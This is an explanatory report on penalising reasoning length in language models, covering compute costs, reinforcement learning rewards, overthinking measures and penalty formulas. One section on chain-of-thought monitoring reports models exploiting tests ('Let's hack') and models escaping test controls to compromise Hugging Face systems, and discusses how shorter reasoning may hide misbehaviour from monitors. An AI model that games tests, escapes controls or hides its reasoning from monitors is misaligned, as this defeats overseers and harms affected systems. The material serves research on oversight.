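# Penalising Thinking Time in Reasoning Models: Compute Saved, Capability Lost and the Effect on Monitoring

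## What it means to penalise thinking time

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. OpenAI's o1 popularised the design, and reasoning models have since become a standard part of new releases (Raschka, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, 2026). The extra text improves results on hard problems, but it takes more computing power every time someone uses the model. Developers can therefore penalise length during training, so that the model learns to reach the same answers with less text. "Thinking time" here means the amount of reasoning text, which is roughly proportional to the time a user waits.

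The penalty may make the model worse at problems that need long reasoning. It may also make the model harder to monitor, because people who oversee AI systems read the chain of thought to find out what a model is doing, and a shorter one may leave out what they are looking for.

### Tokens and what they cost

Language models read and write text in units called tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word.

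Reasoning can use many tokens. *A Survey of Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Models* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reprints the chain of thought of an open model, QwQ-32B, on a question about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. The chain of thought reaches the answer, three, then goes over another reading of "half that much", the units, a possible trick and a possible misreading of the question before giving three again. On an elementary-school maths problem, the same model wrote 1,248 tokens, while a model of equal size that answers directly needed 30. For commercial models, OpenAI's developer guide gives a range from a few hundred reasoning tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. Customers do not see these tokens but pay for them at the same price as ordinary output.

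The first drawback of longer thinking is the extra computation. A model produces text one token at a time, and every token takes a full pass through the network. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, counts two arithmetic operations per token for each of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. QwQ-32B has about 32 billion parameters, so its 1,248 tokens take about 80 trillion operations, compared with about 2 trillion for the 30-token answer.

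On top of that comes attention, the operation by which the model refers back to the text so far. The hundredth token looks back over 99 others and the ten-thousandth over 9,999, so each new token costs a little more than the last. Total attention work then grows with the square of the length, as *ZoomR* (2026) sets out. Halving a long chain of thought halves the arithmetic of the passes but cuts the attention work by about three-quarters. (The saving is smaller when the prompt is long, because the model looks back over the prompt as well.)

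Then there is memory. To avoid recomputing the earlier text at every step, the server keeps two sets of numbers for each token, the keys and the values, in what engineers call the KV cache. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size in bytes for a text of *s* tokens:

cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × *s* × bytes per number

Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and stores each number in 2 bytes. Its key-value cache therefore takes 327,680 bytes per token, or about 3.3 GB for a text of 10,000 tokens. The model's parameters take up 140 GB. Two graphics processors with 80 GB each have at most 20 GB left after loading them, enough for six requests of 10,000 tokens or twelve of 5,000. *Gossamer* (2026) identifies cache memory as a main limit on how many users a server can handle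 at once.

Providers keep the price of a token down by serving many requests together, but long reasoning reduces the saving. Singh explains that the hardware spends most of its time moving numbers out of memory and comparatively little calculating with them. One read of the parameters serves every request in the batch, but each request has its own cache, which the processor must read in full for every new token. Past some length, the cache traffic exceeds the parameter traffic, and a bigger batch no longer helps much. *Kinetics* (2025) finds that beyond 4,096 generated tokens, attention takes 10 to 1,000 times as much compute as the parameters do, counting memory traffic as well as arithmetic. The length at which attention dominates depends on the model and the hardware, but many chains of thought are longer than 4,096 tokens.

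The token count is a decent proxy for compute within a single model, but it can mislead when comparing different models. Press reports in September 2026 said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passes its data through some layers repeatedly before it emits each token, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Raschka explains that such a "looped" model may need fewer reasoning tokens because it does more hidden computation per token. In that case, its token count would fall by more than its compute use.

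### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Models learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One training step runs like this:

1. The model receives 32 problems and writes 16 complete responses to each, reasoning and answer together. Each response is a rollout.
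2. A program scores every rollout. For maths it compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs tests. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0. (A separate reward checks that the reasoning sits between the required tags.)
3. The algorithm compares each rollout with the others on the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the rollout's advantage: A = (r − mean) / std.
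4. An update to the parameters makes the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Two brakes keep the update small: a bound on how far one step can shift the probabilities, and a charge for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If one correct rollout is 600 tokens long and another is 6,000, both earn a reward of 1 and have the same advantage, so the reward doesn't favour the shorter one. If all 16 are correct, every advantage is zero, as *RePO* (2025) points out, and the model learns nothing from the problem, however much the lengths differ.

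A reward for correctness alone therefore does not penalise length, and it can indirectly favour longer responses if they succeed more often. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in this way for 10,400 steps, with no constraint on the reasoning beyond its format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its average response grew steadily longer. It had started checking its work and trying alternatives. Presumably some of that text helped it reach correct answers and some did not, but the reward could not distinguish between them.

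In the version of the algorithm given in *RePO*, the update averages each rollout's contribution over its tokens. Each token in a right rollout is therefore reinforced more strongly if the rollout is short, while each token in a wrong rollout is penalised less if the rollout is long. The first effect favours short rollouts and the second favours long ones, and neither is a length penalty that anyone chose.

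Every training run also has a maximum response length. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that a rollout that hits this limit stops before its answer and scores zero, even if its reasoning was valid. DeepSeek's limit was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 afterwards. Both accuracy and length jumped when it rose, so the old limit had evidently been restricting the model's performance. A limit matters less when it is far above the usual response length. Light-R1's developers, for example, allowed 24,000 tokens, and responses settled at around 9,000.

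### Adding the penalty

A length penalty is any part of the training reward, or any limit on training responses, that favours shorter ones. The formulas vary and the choice matters, but a flat deduction shows the effect. If the two longest right rollouts in the earlier group with 4 right rollouts each have 0.1 deducted from their reward, the short right rollouts have an advantage of 1.85, the long right ones 1.61, and the wrong ones still −0.58. Correctness still matters far more than length, with a mild preference for shorter responses among the right ones.

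The penalty works differently on easy problems. If all 16 rollouts are correct and the longer half receive the deduction, the shorter ones get an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1. Reducing the deduction from 0.1 to 0.01 leaves these advantages unchanged, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks by the same factor. So on problems the model has already mastered, the rewards differ only by length, and this algorithm favours shorter rollouts as strongly with a small penalty as with a large one.

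Successful training of this kind produces thought compression, a lasting fall in reasoning length while the model still solves the problems. The term comes from Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the April announcement of a model whose reinforcement learning, according to the company, "maximizes correctness subject to a penalty on thinking time". *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) describes length penalties as widely adopted and argues that they inevitably reduce performance to some degree. In its experiments, shorter responses were more often correct early in training, so cutting length and raising accuracy went together, but the link weakened as the pressure to shorten continued. Experiments with two penalty designs can't establish that the loss is inevitable, but the pattern is plausible, because once the padding is gone, a penalty can only cut useful reasoning.

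### Compression, effort settings and caps

A model's reasoning can also get shorter for reasons other than a length penalty, so a claim about savings means little until it is clear which mechanism produced them.

Thought compression is a change in the parameters. It happens during training, and the user gets the shorter reasoning without asking for it.

A reasoning effort setting lets a user make a trained model think more or less. OpenAI's developer guide lists values from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" up to "max", though not every model accepts every value (GPT-6.2 Astra rejects "none"). The model's parameters are the same at every setting, and the user can turn the effort back up for the next question. The model must be trained to respond to the setting, and that training may involve length penalties, which is one reason the two are confused.

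A cap stops the text at a fixed number of tokens. OpenAI's customers set it with a parameter called `max_output_tokens`, which counts reasoning and answer together. The model does not plan around the cap. If the reasoning uses up the allowance, the response comes back marked as incomplete, possibly with no answer at all, and the customer still pays for the tokens. OpenAI therefore recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. Qu and colleagues describe a gentler variant, used in a system called s1, that inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model has to answer from what it has written so far. They note that forcing a budget this way can lower accuracy to varying degrees.

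A limit on thinking time during training changes the model's parameters. Rollouts that exceed the limit score zero, so over many steps the model learns to finish in time. Applying the same limit when the model is in use cuts off any response that exceeds it but does not change the parameters.

In practice the mechanisms overlap. A compressed model usually still has effort settings, and its users may still cap its thinking time. Comparing the new model at medium effort with the old one at high effort will show a large saving, but part of it will come from the lower setting. To measure compression, the comparison should use the same effort setting for both models, or preferably the full range of settings for each, with a cap high enough that it rarely applies.

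### Compute per capability level

The saving from a length penalty is best measured by compute per capability level, which is the inference compute a model needs to reach a fixed score on a fixed set of problems. Inference compute is the computing work of running a trained model, as opposed to training it. Token count alone is not enough, since a model that answers at random needs hardly any tokens. Suppose a reasoning model needs 8,000 tokens per problem on average to score 70% on a test, and after length-penalised training it needs 4,000 for the same score. Its compute at that level has fallen by half, or by somewhat more counting attention. If the model cannot reach 70% at any effort setting after that training, it has lost capability and there is no saving to report at that level.

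The fixed score matters because the obvious alternative, dividing quality by compute, can produce a higher number when a model gets worse. Qu and colleagues define reasoning efficiency as such a ratio, averaged over tasks. A model that scores 80% with 4,000 tokens gets 20 points per thousand tokens. If shortening its reasoning to 1,000 tokens lowers its score to 40%, the ratio doubles to 40, though the model now fails most of the problems. The ratio is useful when quality hardly changes, but a higher ratio alone doesn't show that quality was preserved.

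Some claims about saving compute are not about thinking time. In the Muse Spark announcement, Meta reports matching the capabilities of an earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, with over an order of magnitude less compute. That figure refers to pretraining, the first and longest stage of learning from data, not to thought compression. Token prices are also a poor guide to savings. OpenAI warns on its help page that a lower price per token does not necessarily mean a lower total cost, because models differ in how much they write.

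### Why overseers read the chain of thought

Companies pay for a model's reasoning as a means to an answer, but people trying to keep AI systems under control also use it as evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, describes monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour. When models have exploited a flaw in a test or sabotaged a task, their reasoning has often included plain statements of this, such as "Let's hack". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

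The stakes became more concrete in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that several of the company's models escaped the controls on an internal cybersecurity test, got onto the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught this had it been running.

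Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why an overseer can learn something from a model's reasoning. The first is necessity. A standard language model can do only so much in a single pass, so on hard problems it has to use the written text as working memory, and a length penalty cannot remove that text without losing right answers. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to. A penalty directly discourages this, because text that does not help to produce the right answer now lowers the reward. Such text includes padding, but it might also include a remark that the model is relying on a hint in the question or has noticed a way to cheat the test. Korbak and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a length penalty might cause a model to shortcut important reasoning steps. A monitor might also do better with a short text than with the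 same content buried in repetition.

How much reasoning a model could leave unwritten can be partly measured. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al.) tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning. GPT-5.5 correctly answered half of the questions that take a person about three minutes, and the length of question that frontier models get right half the time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. The paper treats these figures as a lower bound on what a model could work out without showing it, and does not claim that current models hide their reasoning. As this bound rises, models need less written reasoning to answer correctly, so a length penalty can remove more of it without a drop in accuracy that would reveal the loss.

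Developers were already reporting weaker monitorability, meaning that an observer can predict less about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's finding that monitorability was substantially lower in GPT-6 Astra than in earlier models. Press reports pointed to the model's looped architecture as the cause. OpenAI released the model even though it calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research program.

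## Finding out whether a model's reasoning is longer than it needs to be

A length penalty can save compute without reducing accuracy only if the model writes more reasoning than it needs. Researchers call this surplus overthinking, and a developer can estimate it from the base model's responses before training with the penalty. To show that a response contains overthinking, the developer has to compare it with a shorter text that would have worked as well, either an earlier part of the same response or another response to the same problem. Length alone is not proof, because a hard problem may need a long chain of thought.

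### Where the right answer first appears

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, compared each response with its own earlier part. The researchers, from Beihang University and ByteDance, split every response into steps at the line breaks and looked for the first step that contained the correct answer. This gives the Ratio of the First Correct Step (RFCS):

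RFCS = number of the first step with the correct answer ÷ total number of steps

A 20-step response that first reaches the right answer at step 12 scores 0.6. A score of 1 means the model stopped as soon as it had the answer.

The researchers ran three open models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. In one response, the model reached the right answer after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452, which The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* describes as cross-checks and reformulations. Over half of the correct responses scored below 1, and the more capable or more heavily trained models did hardly better.

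The 47% of the response that came after the answer in that example should not all be counted as waste. The model doesn't have the answer key used to compute the ratio, so when it first reaches the right answer, that answer is only a candidate. The same habit of checking may catch a mistake on the next problem. The ratio also doesn't count any padding before the answer, such as an indirect way of reaching it.

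### Whether a model can tell when it is done

Cutting the checks is safer if the model's own probabilities distinguish a finished solution from an unfinished one. Normally a model picks each token at random according to its probabilities and follows a single chain of thought. Huang and colleagues built a search that follows several chains at once and scores each one by the average log-probability of its *k* tokens so far:

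Φ = (1/*k*) × Σ log p(token | everything before it)

A high score means the model gives the whole chain a high probability. With four chains, the search accepts a chain as complete once the end-of-reasoning marker is among that chain's eight most likely next tokens, even where ordinary sampling would probably not have selected the marker.

On 100 MATH-500 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model got 84% right with ordinary sampling and wrote 3,419 tokens per response. With the search, it got 92% right and wrote 2,609 tokens. With a variant that scored each chain by its newest token alone, it stopped sooner, at 2,129 tokens, but got only 79% right. So stopping early helped only on chains that had a high probability throughout, and on those chains the end marker consistently ranked first among the candidates when it appeared.

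Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models implicitly know when to stop and that ordinary sampling hides this. "Know" is a strong word here. An eight-point difference on 100 problems is only eight problems, and a search that follows four chains uses more compute than its final token count suggests. But the extra searching does not explain the shorter text, because standard beam search also follows several chains and made responses slightly longer in a separate comparison. The result does show that the model can already produce short correct solutions. Their method, SAGE, does the same search a whole step at a time. Training on a mix of SAGE's chains and ordinary rollouts made the models stop sooner after the first correct answer.

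### Forcing an early answer

The RFCS depends on the model happening to write its answer down. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) avoided this by cutting each response off at every line break and adding a sentence that makes the model answer at once. They recorded the shortest version that produced the right answer. They call the text after that point verbose overthinking if the full response also ended with the right answer, and harmful overthinking if it ended with a wrong one.

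On AIME 2025, Qwen3 wrote 372.5 lines on average and got 58.3% right. Stopping every response at the first sufficient line would have cut the average to 29.9 lines and raised accuracy to 91.7%. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, accuracy would have risen from 55.8% to 77.9%.

No real system can achieve these gains, because finding the stopping point requires the answer key. Some of the gain is also luck, since a model that wavers among four options will eventually land on the right one, and the test counts that as a solution. Caldarella and colleagues found that on questions with images, harmful overthinking was more common when the model had to write its own answer (24%) than when it chose from a list (11%), where lucky guesses are easier. Luck therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the GPQA gain is due to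 luck.

Forcing a model to answer early can also overstate how much reasoning it needs, because some models perform badly when their reasoning is interrupted. *Broken Chains* (2026) finds that cut-off reasoning can produce worse results than no reasoning at all, and that the effect of interruption varies widely between models. With a tenth of the token budget, Grok still got 83% right, while the OpenAI and DeepSeek models fell to near zero.

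Shorter responses do not necessarily remove harmful overthinking. Caldarella and colleagues tried a rule that stops the model once its forced answer has stayed the same for five steps. Average length fell from 17.2 lines to 8.9, and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. The share of responses that reached the right answer but ended on a wrong one rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, presumably because the rule stopped some responses before they could recover. A developer estimating how much compute a length penalty could save should therefore count verbose overthinking but not the harmful kind.

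### Why longer answers are more often wrong

Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a strong link between brevity and accuracy across models and benchmarks. But length may not cause the errors, so a penalty that saves compute won't necessarily make a model more accurate.

Wrong answers can be longer on average than right ones even when length has no effect on accuracy, because hard problems lead to both longer attempts and more wrong answers. Suppose a model gets an easy problem right in 9 of 10 attempts, each about 1,000 tokens long, and a hard one right in 2 of 10 attempts, each about 8,000 tokens long. Within each problem, length makes no difference. Across all 20 attempts, however, the right ones average about 2,300 tokens and the wrong ones about 7,200, roughly three times as long. Someone who saw only these averages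 might conclude that the extra length caused the errors.

Comparing attempts at the same problem holds its difficulty constant. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, did this for ten reasoning models, with 16 attempts at each of about 500 maths and science questions. They subtracted each question's average from both length and correctness, and dropped questions where the attempts were all right or all wrong, since these can't show whether length is related to correctness. In most of the models, shorter attempts at the same question were still more often right. This pattern was most consistent on the harder maths questions and mixed on easy ones. Huang and colleagues cite a similar result by Shrivastava and colleagues. On AIME 2025 problems with both right and wrong answers, the longer response was more likely to be the wrong one 72% of the time.

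Even this doesn't show that length causes errors, because an attempt that takes a wrong turn may run long as the model tries to recover. Feng and colleagues used another model to turn each chain of thought into a graph of steps and mark the branches that the original model had abandoned. The share of steps in abandoned branches predicted errors better than length did, and it was the only one of their three main measures significantly linked to errors in all ten models on both subjects. They then removed abandoned branches from chains that had led to wrong answers and had the models continue from there. Accuracy rose significantly, so the abandoned branches were causing some of the errors by misdirecting the reasoning that followed.

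That is better evidence than a correlation, and it concerns dead ends more than length. A penalty that discourages dead ends could raise accuracy. But it might equally discourage the model from trying a second approach when the first is wrong, because the penalty can't distinguish the two.

The effect of length also depends on how hard the question is. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares attempts of different lengths at the same question, then groups the questions by how often the model solves them. Accuracy stayed high at almost any length on easy questions and low at any length on the hardest. Length made much difference only on questions that the model sometimes solves. On those, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of the correct attempts, and lower for attempts that were shorter or longer than that.

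### The best length for a trained model

Comparing attempts by one model doesn't show what happens when training changes its usual reasoning length. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) tested this in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* by training many copies of each of three small open models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. Within each task, the copies of a model had the same training problems, number of training steps and 16,000-token limit, but differed in the length penalty. The researchers trained the smallest model with three penalty methods at a range of strengths and the other two with one method. They also ran training without a penalty for every model. Because they set the penalty themselves, differences in problem difficulty can't explain the results.

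In most of the comparisons, accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was the 4-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024. The best penalised copy scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the copy trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. The smallest model showed the same pattern on two coding tests.

The researchers used the smallest model to rule out two alternative explanations. Long responses might have scored lower because they hit the test's 32,000-token limit, but the pattern remained when the researchers doubled the limit. Copies with short responses might have learned less because they processed less text in training, but they still did worse when every copy trained for the same amount of time, which gave the short-response copies more training steps.

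Two of the three models were exceptions on AIME 2025, the hardest of the four maths tests. Their accuracy kept rising with length over the whole range, from 27.4% to 35.6% for one and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the other. For one of these models, the copy without a penalty also matched or slightly beat the best penalised copy on the other maths tests. So the best length depends on the model and the task, as *Critical Thinking* (2025) also finds for models that have had no special length training. On problems hard enough for the model, accuracy may peak at a length greater than any the model writes. These models are also small, so their peaks are weak evidence of where a frontier model's would be.

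Nohara and colleagues sampled each problem 16 or 64 times and grouped the samples by answer. They measured mode accuracy, the share of problems on which the most common answer is right, and mode leakage, the average share of samples that give some other answer. More surprisingly, in most settings mode accuracy kept rising with length even where the accuracy of single samples had levelled off or begun to fall. Single-sample accuracy didn't keep rising with mode accuracy because mode leakage rose as well.

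An invented example shows how both can happen at once. Two copies of a model answer two problems ten times each:

| | Shorter reasoning | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 9 right, 1 wrong | 7 right, 3 different wrong answers |
| Problem B | 4 right, 6 with the same wrong answer | 5 right, 5 different wrong answers |
| Accuracy of single samples | 13 of 20 (65%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Mode accuracy | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
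| Mode leakage | 25% | 40% |

Longer reasoning made a shared mistake less common on problem B, so the right answer became the most common one. On problem A, it gave the model more chances to go wrong on a question it usually answers correctly. A user who asks once is better off with the shorter reasoning, but one who asks ten times and takes the majority answer is better off with the longer version. A developer therefore has to know whether users will rely on one response or on a vote before deciding that a model overthinks.

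### When long reasoning is necessary

Some problems require a minimum length of reasoning that no training can remove. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that certain problems are inherently serial, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before, so doing many steps at once does not help. For example, predicting where billiard balls will lie after 50 collisions is serial because each collision depends on where the last one sent the balls. A standard language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take in one pass. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write some of them out, and the text gets longer as the number of steps grows.

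*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different limit, the amount of information a model can carry forward from the text it has read. It proves that, for a simplified mathematical model of a language model, three tasks need a number of reasoning tokens that grows at least in proportion to the size of the input. These include deciding whether a string contains more ones than zeros and whether a path connects two points in a network. The proofs apply to the simplified model, but frontier models behaved much the same way. Their reasoning grew roughly in line with the input, and they failed when the researchers held them to smaller budgets.

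Writing out the steps does not always work, however, even when a problem needs many of them. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, built a dataset of over 23 million statements in propositional logic, each with a machine-checkable proof. They trained some models to write the proof before judging whether the statement is true or false, and others to give the verdict directly. They trained both groups on statements with proofs up to the median length, then tested them on statements with longer proofs.

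Each family of statements has a breadth (how many different statements of a given size it contains) and a depth (how many proof steps a statement takes). The table gives accuracy on the longer problems for a 32-billion-parameter model on the first three families and a 7-billion-parameter model on the last.

| Family of statements | Shape | Direct verdict | Proof first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of propositional logic | Broad, shallow | 78.6% | 88.3% |
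| "If … then" statements only | Broad, shallow | 34.8% | 76.4% |
| Is this item in the list? | Narrow | 100% | 96.6% |
| Pigeonhole problems | Narrow, very deep | 83.4% | 36.6% |

Pigeonhole problems ask whether some hole must hold two pigeons, and their proofs can be extremely long. These were the problems with the most steps to write out, and writing them out more than halved the accuracy. About half of the attempts never reached a verdict before the 32,000-token limit and counted as wrong. Of those that finished, roughly seven in ten were right, so failure to finish explains most of the gap but not all of it. (Most of the test statements were false, so always answering "false" would have scored about 87%. The direct models were not doing that, since they recognised every true statement.)

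The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives another reason: a long trace dilutes the information the model needs. This explanation comes from a much simpler task that Tong and colleagues could analyse mathematically, and they do not present it as a full account of the logic results.

The experiments are only indirect evidence about length penalties, because the models learned to imitate fixed proofs, including dead ends, and had no chance to find shorter ones. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, lets a model shape its own reasoning. Still, the results suggest that the number of steps a problem seems to need is a poor guide to the value of reasoning. Written reasoning helped most on varied problems with short proofs, where a developer might have expected to cut it first, and it failed on the longest proofs mainly because the models could not finish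 them.

### A check to run before training

A developer can look for surplus by asking how short the model's own correct responses get. The check uses only ordinary rollouts from the base model:

1. Sample at least 16 rollouts per problem, at one effort setting and with a length limit that few of them reach. Problems that require a written answer are better than multiple choice, where a very short correct rollout may be a guess.
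2. Group the problems by how often the model solves them: nearly always, sometimes or never. Average length is a poor substitute for the solve rate. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) finds, in small models trained from scratch, that the link between length and difficulty disappears on problems unlike the training data.
3. For each problem with enough correct rollouts, divide the length of the shortest by the average length of the correct ones. Then average this ratio within each group.
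4. Sample a fresh batch and see whether rollouts close to the shortest length are right as often as the others.

Step 3 can introduce a bias, because the more correct rollouts a problem has, the shorter the shortest one tends to be by chance alone. Suppose correct lengths are spread evenly between 2,000 and 6,000 tokens on both an easy and a hard problem. If the easy problem has 15 correct rollouts, the shortest will be about 2,250 tokens on average, or 56% of the mean. If the hard problem has 4, the shortest will be about 2,800, or 70%. The easy problem seems to have more surplus, although both have the same spread of lengths. Drawing the same number of correct rollouts from every problem, say four, removes the bias.

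Step 4 is needed because the shortest correct rollout may be a fluke. *SmartThinker* (2026) warns that this rollout can lie at the extreme of the distribution and that training a model towards it may lower accuracy. Its length is therefore useful as a sign of how much the reasoning could be shortened, but it is a bad training target. The results of *To Think or Not to Think* suggest a target much closer to the average length of correct rollouts for problems that the model sometimes solves.

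If the ratio is low on problems the model nearly always solves, and short rollouts in the fresh batch are right as often as long ones, the model is overthinking those problems and a penalty could remove the excess tokens. If short rollouts do worse on problems the model sometimes solves, the same penalty would lower accuracy on them, which is a reason to adjust the penalty to problem difficulty. Problems the model never solves have no correct rollouts to measure, so the check can't show whether their long responses waste tokens or are still too short.

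## Choosing the basic form of the length penalty

If the base model writes more reasoning than it needs, the developer has to decide how the reward should depend on length. Fine-tuning the model on its own shortest correct responses would avoid this decision, but it can reduce accuracy. Arora and Zanette (2025) tried it on a 7-billion-parameter model in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 56% to 18%. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model keeps trying short solutions and loses reward when they fail.

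Many length penalties build on one of four designs, compared here using a model that attempts one problem four times. Three rollouts are correct, at 400, 600 and 1,100 tokens, and one is wrong, at 300 tokens. A reward for correctness alone gives 1, 1, 1 and 0. The coefficients used below were chosen to make the differences easy to see and are not recommended settings.

### Arora and Zanette: length relative to other correct rollouts

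Arora and Zanette reduce the reward of a correct rollout according to how long it is for that problem:

correct rollout: reward = 1 − α × σ((length − mean) / std)

wrong rollout: reward = 0

The mean and standard deviation (std) come from the correct rollouts on the same problem. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. α sets the strength of the penalty.

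In the example, the correct rollouts have a mean length of 700 tokens and a standard deviation of 294. The 400-token rollout is 1.02 standard deviations below the mean, and the sigmoid maps this to 0.27. With α = 0.4, its reward is 1 − 0.4 × 0.27, or 0.89. The 600-token rollout earns 0.83, the 1,100-token rollout earns 0.68, and the incorrect rollout earns 0.

Normalising by problem avoids penalising hard problems, which need long reasoning, more than easy ones. The sigmoid limits the effect of unusual lengths. A correct rollout loses at most α, so if α is below 1, it gets a higher reward than a wrong one, however long it is.

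Arora and Zanette compute a leave-one-out advantage, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward. For the 400-token rollout, the other three average 0.505, so its advantage is 0.894 − 0.505, or about 0.39.

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 400 tokens | 0.89 | +0.39 | +0.33 |
| Correct, 600 tokens | 0.83 | +0.31 | +0.33 |
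| Correct, 1,100 tokens | 0.68 | +0.11 | +0.33 |
| Wrong, 300 tokens | 0 | −0.80 | −1.00 |

Training still makes all three correct rollouts more likely, especially the shortest. The penalty also lowers the average reward that the wrong rollout is compared with, so training discourages the mistake a little less than it would without the penalty.

A correct rollout always earns more than a wrong one, but its advantage can still be negative. In this group, that happens to the 1,100-token rollout once α exceeds about 0.59, and training then makes a correct solution less likely. If a group of *n* rollouts contains at least one wrong answer, any α below 1/(*n* − 1) keeps the advantage of every correct rollout positive. This is because a correct rollout earns more than 1 − α, while the others average at most (*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1). Arora and Zanette sampled eight rollouts per problem, which puts the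 threshold at 0.14, and they tried values from 0.05 to 0.4. Nohara and colleagues used the same reward in their experiments on the best reasoning length and went up to α = 1.

The main weakness is that the penalty is relative. As the model's responses get shorter, the mean falls with them, and a length that used to receive a high reward becomes average. The formula contains no length at which the pressure to shorten responses stops, so training can make them too short. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, reports that Light-R1's developers limited the reward for shortening correct answers to prevent a "length collapse" early in training. Arora and Zanette acknowledge that α does not correspond to any particular length, so a developer who needs responses of about 2,000 tokens has to find the right α by trial and error.

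The normalisation also discards the size of the differences in length. At α = 0.4, two correct rollouts of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens earn rewards of 0.89 and 0.71. Rollouts of 1,000 and 1,010 tokens earn the same two rewards, although saving ten tokens is worth nothing. If only one rollout is correct, the standard deviation is zero, so the formula needs a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The lone correct rollout then earns 1 − α/2 whatever its length, which is sensible on a problem that the model rarely solves.

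### Kimi k1.5: position between the shortest and the longest

The developers of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also compared rollouts within a group, but they measured each one against the two extremes. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give the reward in this form:

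λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

correct rollout: reward = 1 + β × λ

wrong rollout: reward = β × min(0, λ)

The shortest rollout in the group has λ = 0.5 and the longest has λ = −0.5. A correct rollout gets a bonus if its length is below the midpoint between those two rollouts' lengths and a deduction if it is above. A wrong rollout can get the deduction but not the bonus.

The formula takes the shortest and longest lengths from all rollouts, including wrong ones, so the range in the example runs from 300 to 1,100 tokens. The correct rollouts have λ values of 0.375, 0.125 and −0.5. With β = 0.4, their rewards are 1.15, 1.05 and 0.80. The wrong rollout has λ = 0.5, but the formula uses the minimum of λ and 0 for wrong answers, so it gets no bonus for being short.

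This is easy to compute and explain, but a single outlier can change the scale for all the other rollouts. Suppose the wrong attempt had run to 3,000 tokens. The correct rollouts would then earn 1.20, 1.17 and 1.09. The gap between the 400-token solution and the 1,100-token one would shrink from 0.35 to 0.11, although neither had changed. Under Arora and Zanette's reward the gap would stay the same, because only correct rollouts enter the mean and standard deviation. Kimi's reward is also relative, so it has no natural stopping point either.

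### ThinkPrune: a hard token budget

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, left the reward for correctness alone and tightened the maximum response length:

reward = 1 if the first *L* tokens contain a correct final answer, and 0 otherwise

With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the 400-token and 600-token rollouts earn 1. The budget cuts off the 1,100-token rollout before its answer, so it earns 0, as does the wrong rollout. The leave-one-out calculation gives the first two an advantage of +0.67 and the other two −0.67, so training discourages the long correct solution as strongly as the wrong answer.

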